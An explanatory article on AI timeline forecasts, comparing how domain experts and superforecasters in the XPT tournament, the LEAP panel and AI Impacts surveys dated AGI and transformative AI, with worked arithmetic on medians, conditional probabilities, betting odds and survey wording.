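# Short AI timelines: how experts and superforecasters disagree, and why sceptics decline large bets

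## What is forecast, who forecasts it, and what a bet says about a probability

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some very high level of ability or economic effect. People with *short timelines* think that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, will probably arrive within about ten years. Leaders of the big AI companies tend to say this. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compares those leaders' public statements, which put human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, with the forecasts of 339 specialists, most of whom expected slower progress.

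Much of the evidence on how specialists and practised forecasters differ comes from one organisation, the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a four-month exercise in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. Since June 2025 it has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the repeated survey that Murphy and colleagues describe.

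### The median is one point on a curve

A forecast such as "AGI in 2045" leaves out most of what the forecaster believes. A full timeline gives the probability that the event will have happened by each date. The *median year* is the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance. Researchers often also ask for the 25th and 75th percentiles, the years by which the forecaster gives it a 25% and a 75% chance.

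Take two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, who have the same median.

| Chance that the event has happened by | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2% | 25% |
| 2040 | 25% | 42% |
| 2045 | 50% | 50% |
| 2050 | 75% | 54% |
| 2090 | 99% | 75% |

Ana thinks the remaining problems are hard but familiar, and that steady work will solve them in the 2040s. Ben thinks present methods may be almost enough, and that if they are not, nobody knows how long the rest will take. Anyone who recorded only their medians would count them as agreeing. But if a government is deciding what to do before 2030, Ana's forecast implies that it can more or less ignore the possibility of the problems being solved by then, while Ben's gives that a one-in-four chance.

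A forecaster's probabilities can rise unevenly over time for reasons that have little to do with technology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. He gave 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. The 2027 figure was so low because the question counted a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, had accepted the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication.

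A group's median is the middle one of its members' answers. Without a range, it doesn't show how much the members disagree or how uncertain each of them is. Across the LEAP questions that let people express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attributed 51% of the total variation to differences between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty.

A *conditional median*, the median year on the assumption that the event happens before some limit, can also mislead readers. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute first asked panellists how likely AGI was before 2100, and the median expert gave 80%. It then asked for the year, supposing that AGI does come before 2100, and the median expert gave 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The year 2050 is therefore a conditional median, and without the condition the chance of AGI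 by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. An overall chance of 50% needs a conditional chance of 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%, which a straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures places in the late 2050s, seven or eight years later than the conditional median. This arithmetic is rough, since the median expert on one question need not be the median expert on the other.

### What has to arrive

The term "transformative AI" goes back to Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that now goes by the name Coefficient Giving. The rough version is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed version, which any one of these would satisfy:

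- AI that could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI that could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of hiring people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives such a transition itself.

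Karnofsky put the chance of this within 20 years at 10% or more. That is also a timeline, although it gives no median, and it is a much weaker claim than people with short timelines make.

In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser complains that most readers misunderstood the comparison with the industrial revolution, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something far smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed much more after the industrial revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

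A system that only sped up science would count as transformative AI if the speedup were large enough. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) has to be broader, matching or beating skilled people at most cognitive work. Most people in the field would accept something like that definition, but a forecasting question needs a test that somebody can apply, and each survey uses its own.

LEAP's demanding 2026 test required a commercially available system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The question resolves when more than half of LEAP's panellists agree that such a system exists.

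The XPT forecasts covered three outcomes, any of which could be called an "AI timeline" in conversation. Hadshar (2023) compares them in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* For "advanced AI", a single system had to pass a two-hour Turing test in which the questioner tries to expose the machine, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play. A follow-up survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that changes the world as profoundly as that would. Its test for transformative AI was a year in which world output exceeds 115% of the highest output of any earlier year. The skilled forecasters in the tournament gave advanced AI a 50% chance by 2060, AGI a 13% chance by 2070 and transformative AI a 3.8% chance by 2070.

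A test can also be too strict in some ways and too lenient in others. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* makes both criticisms of the definition in a widely cited AGI question on Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public. The definition requires general robotic skills, which a system could lack and still do every remote office job. But it does not require long independent projects or new scientific ideas, so a system might meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

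Even a perfect test of ability would not show what happens after a system passes it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, separate three moments: when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when products and workplaces widely use it; and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. The gaps between them can be long. Productivity rose across American manufacturing two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so the history of electricity may be a poor guide. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Sarma and colleagues do not think definitions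 explain all the disagreement, though, because people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

### Who makes the forecasts

The term "superforecaster" comes from a ranking in a forecasting tournament. Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, paid five university teams to compete at predicting world events. The Good Judgment Project, a team of volunteer forecasters and the researchers who studied them, won in each of the four years. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023), the organisers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which squares the difference between the probability a person gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. On a yes-or-no question, a 90% forecast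 has a squared difference of 0.01 if the event occurs and 0.81 if it does not, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. The superforecasters were the most accurate 2% in each tournament year.

Some people became superforecasters later, through Good Judgment Inc., a company that grew out of the project. It runs an open forecasting site and adds a small number of the site's best performers to the list. According to Murphy and colleagues, most superforecasters qualified through the original tournament, and research found that these people stayed unusually accurate over several years, so luck is an unlikely explanation for their results.

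According to *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, the tournament's questions concerned geopolitical, economic and military events, and typically settled within 12 months. One asked whether the Turkish government would release the imprisoned Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan before 1 April 2013. IARPA needed short-term questions so that it could check the answers. Hadshar finds only limited evidence on whether skill at such questions carries over to a technical field, or to a date several decades away.

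In the studies discussed here, a *domain expert* is someone the organisers recruited for knowledge of AI or a related field, such as AI policy or economics. Experts did not need a record of accurate forecasts. The XPT organisers invited people who had studied existential risks, formally or informally, to put themselves forward. The 89 experts who took part included specialists in nuclear weapons and biological risks, and only nine AI specialists gave a date for advanced AI.

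LEAP's organisers recruited more widely. They compiled lists of highly cited computer scientists and authors of top-rated conference papers, economists who study technology, staff of AI companies, and researchers at policy institutes, invited people from those lists, and let them recommend others. The 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters answer the same questions and seem to put in more effort, spending a median of 90 minutes on each survey against 44 for the experts.

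People who accept such an invitation may differ from those who ignore it. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which worry about advanced AI is common, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of the leading AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents but 18% of invitees. The researchers reweighted the answers to correct for both differences, and the main results hardly changed. Reweighting can only correct for measured characteristics, but I would expect these two to matter most.

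### From odds to probabilities

A bet requires people to risk money on a probability they could otherwise state for free. Simple arithmetic converts the odds of a bet into a probability.

Suppose a person stakes 1 to win 4 on AGI arriving by 2030. If it arrives, they gain 4; if not, they lose 1. If the probability that it arrives is *p*, they gain 4*p* and lose 1 − *p* on average. The bet breaks even when 4*p* = 1 − *p*, so *p* = 1/5, or 20%. This break-even probability is the bet's *implied probability*. In general, staking *s* to win *w* breaks even at *s* / (*s* + *w*).

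Prices in a prediction market, where traders buy and sell contracts on future events, work the same way. In an example from Mellers and colleagues, a contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. If it trades at $0.60, a buyer stakes 60 cents to win 40, and the implied probability is 60%.

Whoever takes the other side of the AGI bet stakes 4 to win 1, so they need to be more than 80% sure that AGI won't arrive by 2030 to expect a gain. Ana and Ben have the same median forecast, but they could make this bet with each other and both expect to gain. Ben, who gives AGI by 2030 a 25% chance, expects to gain 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 for each 1 he stakes. Ana, who gives it a 2% chance, expects to gain 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 4 = 0.90 for each 4 she stakes.

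Ana should in principle accept far worse terms. At 2% she breaks even when she stakes 49 to win 1, so someone who firmly believes that something is very unlikely should be willing to risk a lot to win a little. If Ana accepts a bet, and we assume she wants to make money, we learn that her probability is on the favourable side of the bet's break-even point. A refusal shows much less, because people turn down bets for many reasons.

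This leaves two puzzles. The first is that people with proven forecasting skill and people with knowledge of the subject have given different dates for advanced AI, so anyone planning for the 2030s has to decide whose forecasts to use. In the XPT, superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2030, as judged by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, at 1%, while the domain experts, of whom only five answered, put it at 9%. The two groups also disagreed widely about the dangers of AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, with rewards for sharing good arguments, did not materially change either group's views.

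The other puzzle is that people who call short timelines very unlikely often refuse to bet large sums against them, even at odds that look generous by their own estimates. Either they do not fully believe those estimates, or the break-even calculation leaves out something that matters when they have money at stake.

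## The median years given by experts and superforecasters from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the superforecasters in the XPT gave a median date for advanced AI 14 years later than the AI experts did. In the spring of 2026 the superforecasters on the LEAP panel gave a median date for AGI three years earlier than the panel's experts did. Some of this reversal is a real change of mind, and some of it comes from asking different people different questions.

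### The 2022 tournament

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered research on superforecasters, set up the XPT with colleagues. In their call for participants, *Participate in the hybrid forecasting persuasion tournament*, they asked for people who could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks, and offered $2,000 to $10,000 depending on engagement and accuracy.

According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone. Superforecasters and experts then debated in separate online groups, and the organisers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second round of debate. Everyone then submitted another individual forecast. The published medians therefore summarise individual forecasts, and no team had to agree on a number.

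Forecasters in 2022 could not be paid for being right about 2100, so the organisers offered bonuses to participants who both wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted the other participants' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes this as a test of whether such skills are an early sign of reliability about the distant future. The bonuses are an imperfect substitute for rewarding accuracy, since a person who is right when everyone else is wrong earns nothing for predicting the others.

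The debates changed few minds, and the format may be part of the reason. In a comment on the announcement, one participant recalled being on a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where feedback often took more than a week to arrive. By then, the participant had forgotten the reasoning behind the forecast and had only their own notes. Another commenter put the dropout rate at 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. If the experts who left held different views from those who stayed, the expert medians are off by an unknown amount.

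The institute's posts give different breakdowns of the 169 participants. Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while Williams counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, so one of them presumably swapped the numbers. Williams's count is a little more plausible, because Hadshar also reports that 78 superforecasters answered a survey after the tournament, which would be nearly all of them if there were only 80. The discrepancy hardly matters for the AI dates, because most participants didn't answer those questions.

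### The dates from 2022

For advanced AI, defined as a single system passing the set of tests described earlier, participants gave their 5th percentile, median and 95th percentile years. For AGI, they gave the chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm its existence by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Everyone stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The table gives each group's median answers. The "all experts" column includes people whose expertise lay outside AI.

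| XPT question | Superforecasters | All experts | AI domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI, median year | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Advanced AI, 5th to 95th percentile | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |
| People answering | 32–34 | 23–24 | 9 |
| Chance of AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Chance of AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| People answering | 27–32 | 12–15 | 5 |

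The groups disagreed much more about when than about whether. The domain experts' probability for 2050 was more than double the superforecasters', but by 2100 the two were only 12 percentage points apart. A straight line between the 2050 and 2100 figures reaches 50% in about 2077 for the superforecasters and about 2055 for the domain experts. This method is crude over half a century, but it suggests a gap of about 22 years on the Bostrom question, compared with 14 for advanced AI. The two groups' ranges for advanced AI also overlap a great deal, and each includes the other group's median.

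The expert figures come from very few people. With five answers, the median is one person's answer, the third-highest. If the five were a random draw from all AI experts, the chance that the true median of the whole profession fell outside their range would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, because all five would have to be on the same side of it. So an interval with roughly 95% confidence would have to stretch from the lowest answer to the highest. But the five weren't a random draw, because they had volunteered for a tournament about threats to humanity.

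The sample of experts mattered a lot on one question, which the organisers asked twice in the same words. The question was how likely it is that growth in world output will meet the 115% test for transformative AI by 2100. In the tournament, five domain experts gave 25% and 34 superforecasters gave 2.75%. In the follow-up survey, held between November 2022 and February 2023, 23 domain experts gave 5% and 78 superforecasters gave 3%. The gap between the two groups fell from about 22 points to two. The survey also differed from the tournament in offering no reward for accuracy and involving no discussion, but the superforecasters' answer barely moved under the same changes.

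The follow-up also included a question on AGI by 2070, using the labour-replacing definition given earlier. Superforecasters gave 13%, the 23 domain experts 20%, and all 59 responding experts 25%. The tournament answers were much higher even though they were for 2050, with superforecasters giving 20.5% and the five domain experts 46%. The follow-up had more respondents and a stricter definition, and the two effects can't be separated. Experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters in every version, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the wording and on who replied.

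The superforecasters' late dates are consistent with their other forecasts. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, published in 2020, uses comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, and then estimates when somebody could afford that much. Hadshar replaced some of the model's inputs with the superforecasters' answers but kept Cotra's estimate of the computation required. This gave a chance of about 3% that the necessary computation would be affordable by 2030, 20% by 2050 and 61% by 2100, compared with 8%, 46% and 78% from Cotra's own inputs. The superforecasters' direct answers on AGI were 1%, 20.5% and 74.8%, which are quite close to the results from their inputs, at least until the middle of the century. This agreement doesn't show that the dates are right, because the calculation still relies on Cotra's estimate.

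Other practised forecasters gave much earlier dates at about the same time. Samotsvety, a forecasting team that has done well in public competitions, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. They defined AGI as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human who has access to experts. They answered in January 2023, after ChatGPT came out, but one product probably doesn't account for the difference between 1% and 31%. On the day the XPT closed, the median on Metaculus was 2040 for its stricter AGI question and 2028 for its weaker one. So forecasters with good records on short-range questions did not all share the XPT median of 2060.

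The Bostrom question first resolves in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 shorter-term questions that have already resolved, which are separate from the forecast dates.

### A panel that answers every month

LEAP is a survey and, unlike the XPT, has no teams or debates. For a quantity that will later be measured, such as the share of US electricity that AI uses, panellists give a median and usually the 25th and 75th percentiles. For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, Murphy and colleagues report a median of 18% and a 25th percentile of 9%. The median expert is therefore 75% sure that the share will be at least 9%, up from about 4% in late 2024.

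Panellists also explain their answers in writing. In the first three waves, 47% of superforecasters' explanations ran to more than 100 words, compared with 25% of experts'. Some questions have no official statistic to settle them, and for several of these the institute plans to use the panel's later judgement as the answer.

In the first three waves, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed. Where they differed, the experts usually expected more progress. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists also gave similar forecasts, which is surprising because people often assume that economists are more sceptical.

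The fourth wave, in late 2025, showed the same pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* includes forecasts of how much power the world's largest data centres will be able to draw by the end of 2030. Experts forecast 92 gigawatts and superforecasters 86, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The institute also asked when three companies with five or fewer employees would each report a valuation of at least $10 billion. The experts' median was 2032 and the superforecasters' was 2033.

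These LEAP results don't necessarily conflict with the XPT. Most of the questions concern particular quantities in 2030 or 2040, whereas the largest disagreement about AGI in 2022 was over the middle of the century. Two people can agree about data centres in 2030 and still disagree about whether machines will do most professional work by 2050.

### The 23% that was not a probability

The first waves had no question about the date of AGI. The closest question was about general AI progress by the end of 2030, for which the institute wrote three scenarios. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. Murphy and colleagues at first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

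The panellists had not been giving probabilities. The institute had asked them what percentage of LEAP panellists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes three questions here:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer?
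- What share of the panel will answer "rapid"?

The institute asked the third question, described the second in a footnote, and reported the answers in its main text as if it had asked the first.

Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel has a 90% chance of calling progress rapid if it is and a 20% chance if it isn't. Then the chance that the panel says "rapid" is 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. So a forecaster who thinks the panel can make mistakes should give different answers to the first two questions.

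The best answer to the third question also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" in a world of rapid progress and 20% in any other world. To minimise the squared error, which is the measure the institute used, a forecaster should give the average of the two shares, weighted by how likely each world is, which is again about 36%. To minimise the absolute error, they should give the median outcome, which is 20% because rapid progress is the less likely case.

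The published 23% is consistent with very different beliefs about the chance of rapid progress. On the same assumptions, a forecaster who reasoned carefully and answered 23% must have put that chance at about 4%, since 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.04 is roughly 0.23. A forecaster who gave the same answer but trusted the panel completely would have put the chance at 23%. One who thought that only 60% of the panel would recognise rapid progress, and that none would report it if it hadn't happened, would have put the chance at 38%.

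Most panellists probably did none of this. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios, and did not restate at the end what it was asking. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, admitted that he answered the wrong question. titotal thinks many others did the same. If so, the 23% may be close to what the experts believed after all, but nobody can check.

Connacher Murphy and Ezra Karger of the institute accepted the point about wording, and the report now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. They defended the design, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and that the institute can only score forecasts if it has an agreed way of settling them. Karger added that asking people what their peers will say is useful when a panellist is stubborn, because it separates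 that person's own view from the group's. titotal replied that one question can't do this, because somebody who thinks rapid progress has a 50% probability and trusts the panel would give the same answer as somebody who thinks the panel will choose at random. titotal would ask for both the forecaster's own probability and a prediction of the panel's vote.

Another objection, from a commenter under titotal's post, concerned the scenarios. Panellists who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no lower option to choose, and such a demanding lowest option may have raised their other answers. The objection is strongest on robots, because even the slow scenario included household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030, while the Metaculus median for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032.

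The error affected one of the 18 questions, and Karger and titotal agree that it does not change the main findings. But that question was the closest to what most readers wanted to know, and the 23% can't be taken as the chance experts gave to AGI by 2030.

### What the panel said about AGI in 2026

LEAP asked directly about AGI in its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It used the demanding test described earlier, which sets the standard at the 90th-percentile professional. That standard is based on how well people performed in 2025, so it doesn't rise if professionals improve by using AI. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary describes the test more loosely, as outperforming the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which would be harder than beating the 90th percentile. The panellists presumably saw the detailed version.

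The median superforecaster and the median expert both gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the superforecasters' median year was 2047 and the experts' was 2050.

These are conditional medians. Multiplying the experts' conditional percentages by 0.8 gives their approximate chances without the condition.

| AGI by | Experts, if it comes before 2100 | Experts, without the condition |
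|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

As worked out earlier, the unconditional median is the year in which the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. If the experts' probability rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065, it reaches that level halfway, in 2057. The institute's summary gives no quartiles for the superforecasters, but if their curve has the same shape as the experts' and is shifted three years earlier, their unconditional median is about 2054. The median expert therefore gives AGI somewhat less than a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, which is far from the view that it will probably arrive by then.

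Assuming a straight line is the smaller problem with this calculation. The experts put 25 points of probability on the 11 years from 2039 to 2050, 25 on the next 15 years, and 25 on the last 35 years of the century. Their probability per year falls over time, so more of the middle 25 points probably belongs in the early 2050s than in the early 2060s, and the median is likely to be a year or so before 2057.

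Combining two medians can cause a larger error. Suppose a panel has three members. The first gives AGI this century a 95% chance and a conditional median of 2050, the second 80% and 2070, and the third 45% and 2040. The group's medians are 80% and 2050, the same as the experts'. But the first member's unconditional median is just after 2050, the second's is well after 2070, and the third has no median before 2100 because they think AGI this century is less likely than not. The group's unconditional median is therefore the second member's, more than a decade later than the calculation suggests. The error is probably smaller for the real panel, because people who think AGI is likely tend to expect it sooner, but confirming this would require the individual answers.

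The date also refers to agreement among panellists, which could come after the technology itself. A company might keep a system private at first, and people might argue for years about whether it beats lawyers as well as programmers. If panellists allowed for such a delay, their dates for the technology would be earlier than 2050 and 2047. They might also have worried that the panel would agree too soon, which would have the opposite effect. The difficulty titotal found in the scenario question also applies here, though less strongly, because this time the institute asked for a probability and a year.

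### Eight-hour tasks and the Richter scale

In the same wave, the superforecasters also expected a measurable milestone sooner than the experts did. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a software task a model can complete, based on the time a human expert would need. The institute asked when a model would first succeed 80% of the time on tasks of eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037.

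Experts forecast that this measure would rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, and superforecasters forecast 3.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The best evidence of people changing their minds comes from another question, which the institute had already asked in the first wave. It uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at level 8 (the century), agriculture at level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10. Panellists divided their probability among the levels that AI might reach by 2040, and the institute averaged the levels, weighted by probability.

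Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, about nine months apart, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, which narrowed the difference between the groups from 0.36 to 0.17. In the first wave, the most common first choice among superforecasters was a technology of the decade, which 38% ranked most likely. By the eighth wave, it was a technology of the century, at 43%. Of all the repeat participants, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one.

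A forecast of level 9 or 10 on the scale is also roughly a forecast of transformative AI, since Murphy and colleagues give the Industrial Revolution as an example of a technology of the millennium. The experts gave those two levels a combined 35% chance by 2040, and the superforecasters gave them 31.5%. On the AGI question, the experts' figures imply only about a 22% chance by 2040. Part of the gap may be because the 35% is an average, which a few very confident people can pull up, while the 22% comes from medians. Panellists may also think that AI can change the world that much without passing LEAP's test in every occupation.

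The Forecasting Research Institute's reports on the next two waves contain no newer date for AGI. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and the groups were again close. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 some event driven by AI will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups put the median year at 2035 if such an event happens. The tenth wave, which ran until 7 July, was about benefits. Most of the forecasts in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* are about what the future would be like if AI advanced slowly or rapidly, so the wave can't be used to work out when AGI will come.

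### How far the gap closed

The XPT's Bostrom question and LEAP's AGI question are the most comparable, since both are about when somebody will agree that AGI exists. The LEAP figures for 2050 are the conditional answers multiplied by 0.8. The superforecasters' figure also rests on the assumption that their curve rises about as steeply as the experts' does around 2050.

| Chance of AGI | XPT, October 2022 | LEAP, April–May 2026 |
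|---|---|---|
| By 2050, superforecasters | 20.5% | about 44% |
| By 2050, experts | 46% | 40% |
| By 2100, superforecasters | 74.8% | 80% |
| By 2100, experts | 87% | 80% |

At face value, the gap has closed, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. The probability they gave to AGI by 2050 roughly doubled, while the experts' fell slightly. Answers to the repeated Richter-scale question support the finding that the superforecasters' probability rose, since the same people answered each time and the superforecasters' forecasts changed more than the experts'. That rise also fits the wider trend. Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though they think that narrow resolution criteria make such dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

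The experts' apparent shift towards later dates is much weaker evidence, because a different and much larger group of experts answered the second time. The XPT's 46% came from five people. Readers of the institute's XPT announcement pointed out that about 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters, so the experts came disproportionately from a community where many people expect advanced AI soon. A panel as broad as LEAP's would probably have given later dates than the XPT's five even in 2022. The follow-up survey, in which 23 domain experts gave 20% for AGI by 2070, suggests the same.

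The gap may therefore never have been as wide as 14 years. If the XPT had recruited LEAP's experts, the difference in 2022 might have been a few years, and the superforecasters' later change of mind would have taken them three years past the experts, where they are now. Or the experts may have changed their minds too, and the change in the panel's membership hid it. The published medians are consistent with either explanation.

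The two surveys also use different tests. The XPT's 2060 and 2046 are dates for advanced AI, which a system could reach without being able to do anybody's job, while LEAP's test for AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation. A forecaster whose view of the technology never changed would therefore give a later date in LEAP than in the XPT. The superforecasters gave an earlier conditional date for LEAP's harder test, and even their unconditional median, about 2054, is before 2060. So their views have probably shifted since 2022 by more than the difference between the two years. The experts gave a later date for the harder test, as one would expect if their views hadn't changed, so it is unclear whether they did.

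## Why the medians differ

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 about when machines will be able to do everything that people do. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 on one wording of the question and by 2116 on another. That 69-year gap is far larger than any between experts and superforecasters in the XPT or LEAP, so a difference between two surveys can easily reflect little more than wording. Wording explains less of the disagreement within the XPT or LEAP, because both groups answered the same questions. The makeup of the expert group matters more there, as does how people reason about a technology with no close precedent.

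### Every task or every occupation

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The earlier date is for "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The later date is for "full automation of labour", when it would be possible to build machines that do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, AI Impacts told respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

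An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, or very nearly, and the forecast dates for the two should be close together. Sarma and colleagues explain the later date for occupations by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. The survey's instructions rule out that reading, although some respondents may have skimmed them.

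Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the two questions also differed in context. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when several particular occupations would be automated. Someone who has just chosen a date for surgeons has a hard case in mind when they reach the general question. This effect may explain most of the difference, but nobody has shown that it does.

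The newest survey, which AI Impacts took in December 2024 and published in September 2026, shows the same kind of difference. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the researchers still don't know why the difference is so large. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reached 50%.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
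|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Both dates have moved earlier, and the date for occupations has moved much further. The 2024 answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them, so they are weak evidence of what the same researchers think now.

A less obvious choice of wording also shifts the dates. AI Impacts randomly assigned half of the respondents to name the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave its chance of happening within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 or 40 years. In Adamczewski's tables for 2023, the median respondent in the first group put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 20 years away, in about 2043. In the second group, the median chance was only 30% within 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years, in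 about 2063.

This complicates the comparison between the XPT and LEAP. XPT participants gave the chance of AGI by 2030, 2050 and 2100, the form that produces later dates. LEAP panellists gave the chance of AGI this century and then supplied years. If superforecasters are as sensitive to the form of a question as AI researchers are, the change of form explains part of the apparent rise in the probability they gave to AGI by 2050, from 20.5% to about 44%. Their answers to the repeated Richter-scale question show that they did come to expect more from AI, but not how far their AGI dates moved.

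Wording may also explain why experts gave a later date for what should be an easier test. In December 2024 AI researchers forecast that machines would be able to do every task, including physical ones, by 2042. LEAP's experts gave a conditional median of 2050 for a test that leaves out physical work. But the LEAP test requires a system to beat professionals occupation by occupation, and in every survey where AI Impacts tried both wordings, respondents gave later dates when the question named occupations.

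### One curve from many opinions

The 2047 figure is the year in which the average probability reaches 50%, not the middle respondent's answer. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves, which gives people with extreme views a lot of influence. For full automation, most respondents gave very low probabilities for 2040, but a minority who gave high ones pulled the average well above the median. A majority think full automation is near-certain by 2500, but enough people doubt it to pull the average down, so that it does not reach 80% until 2843.

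Adamczewski redid the analysis with two main changes. He pooled the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight, and he took the median probability for each year instead of the mean. The result is a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

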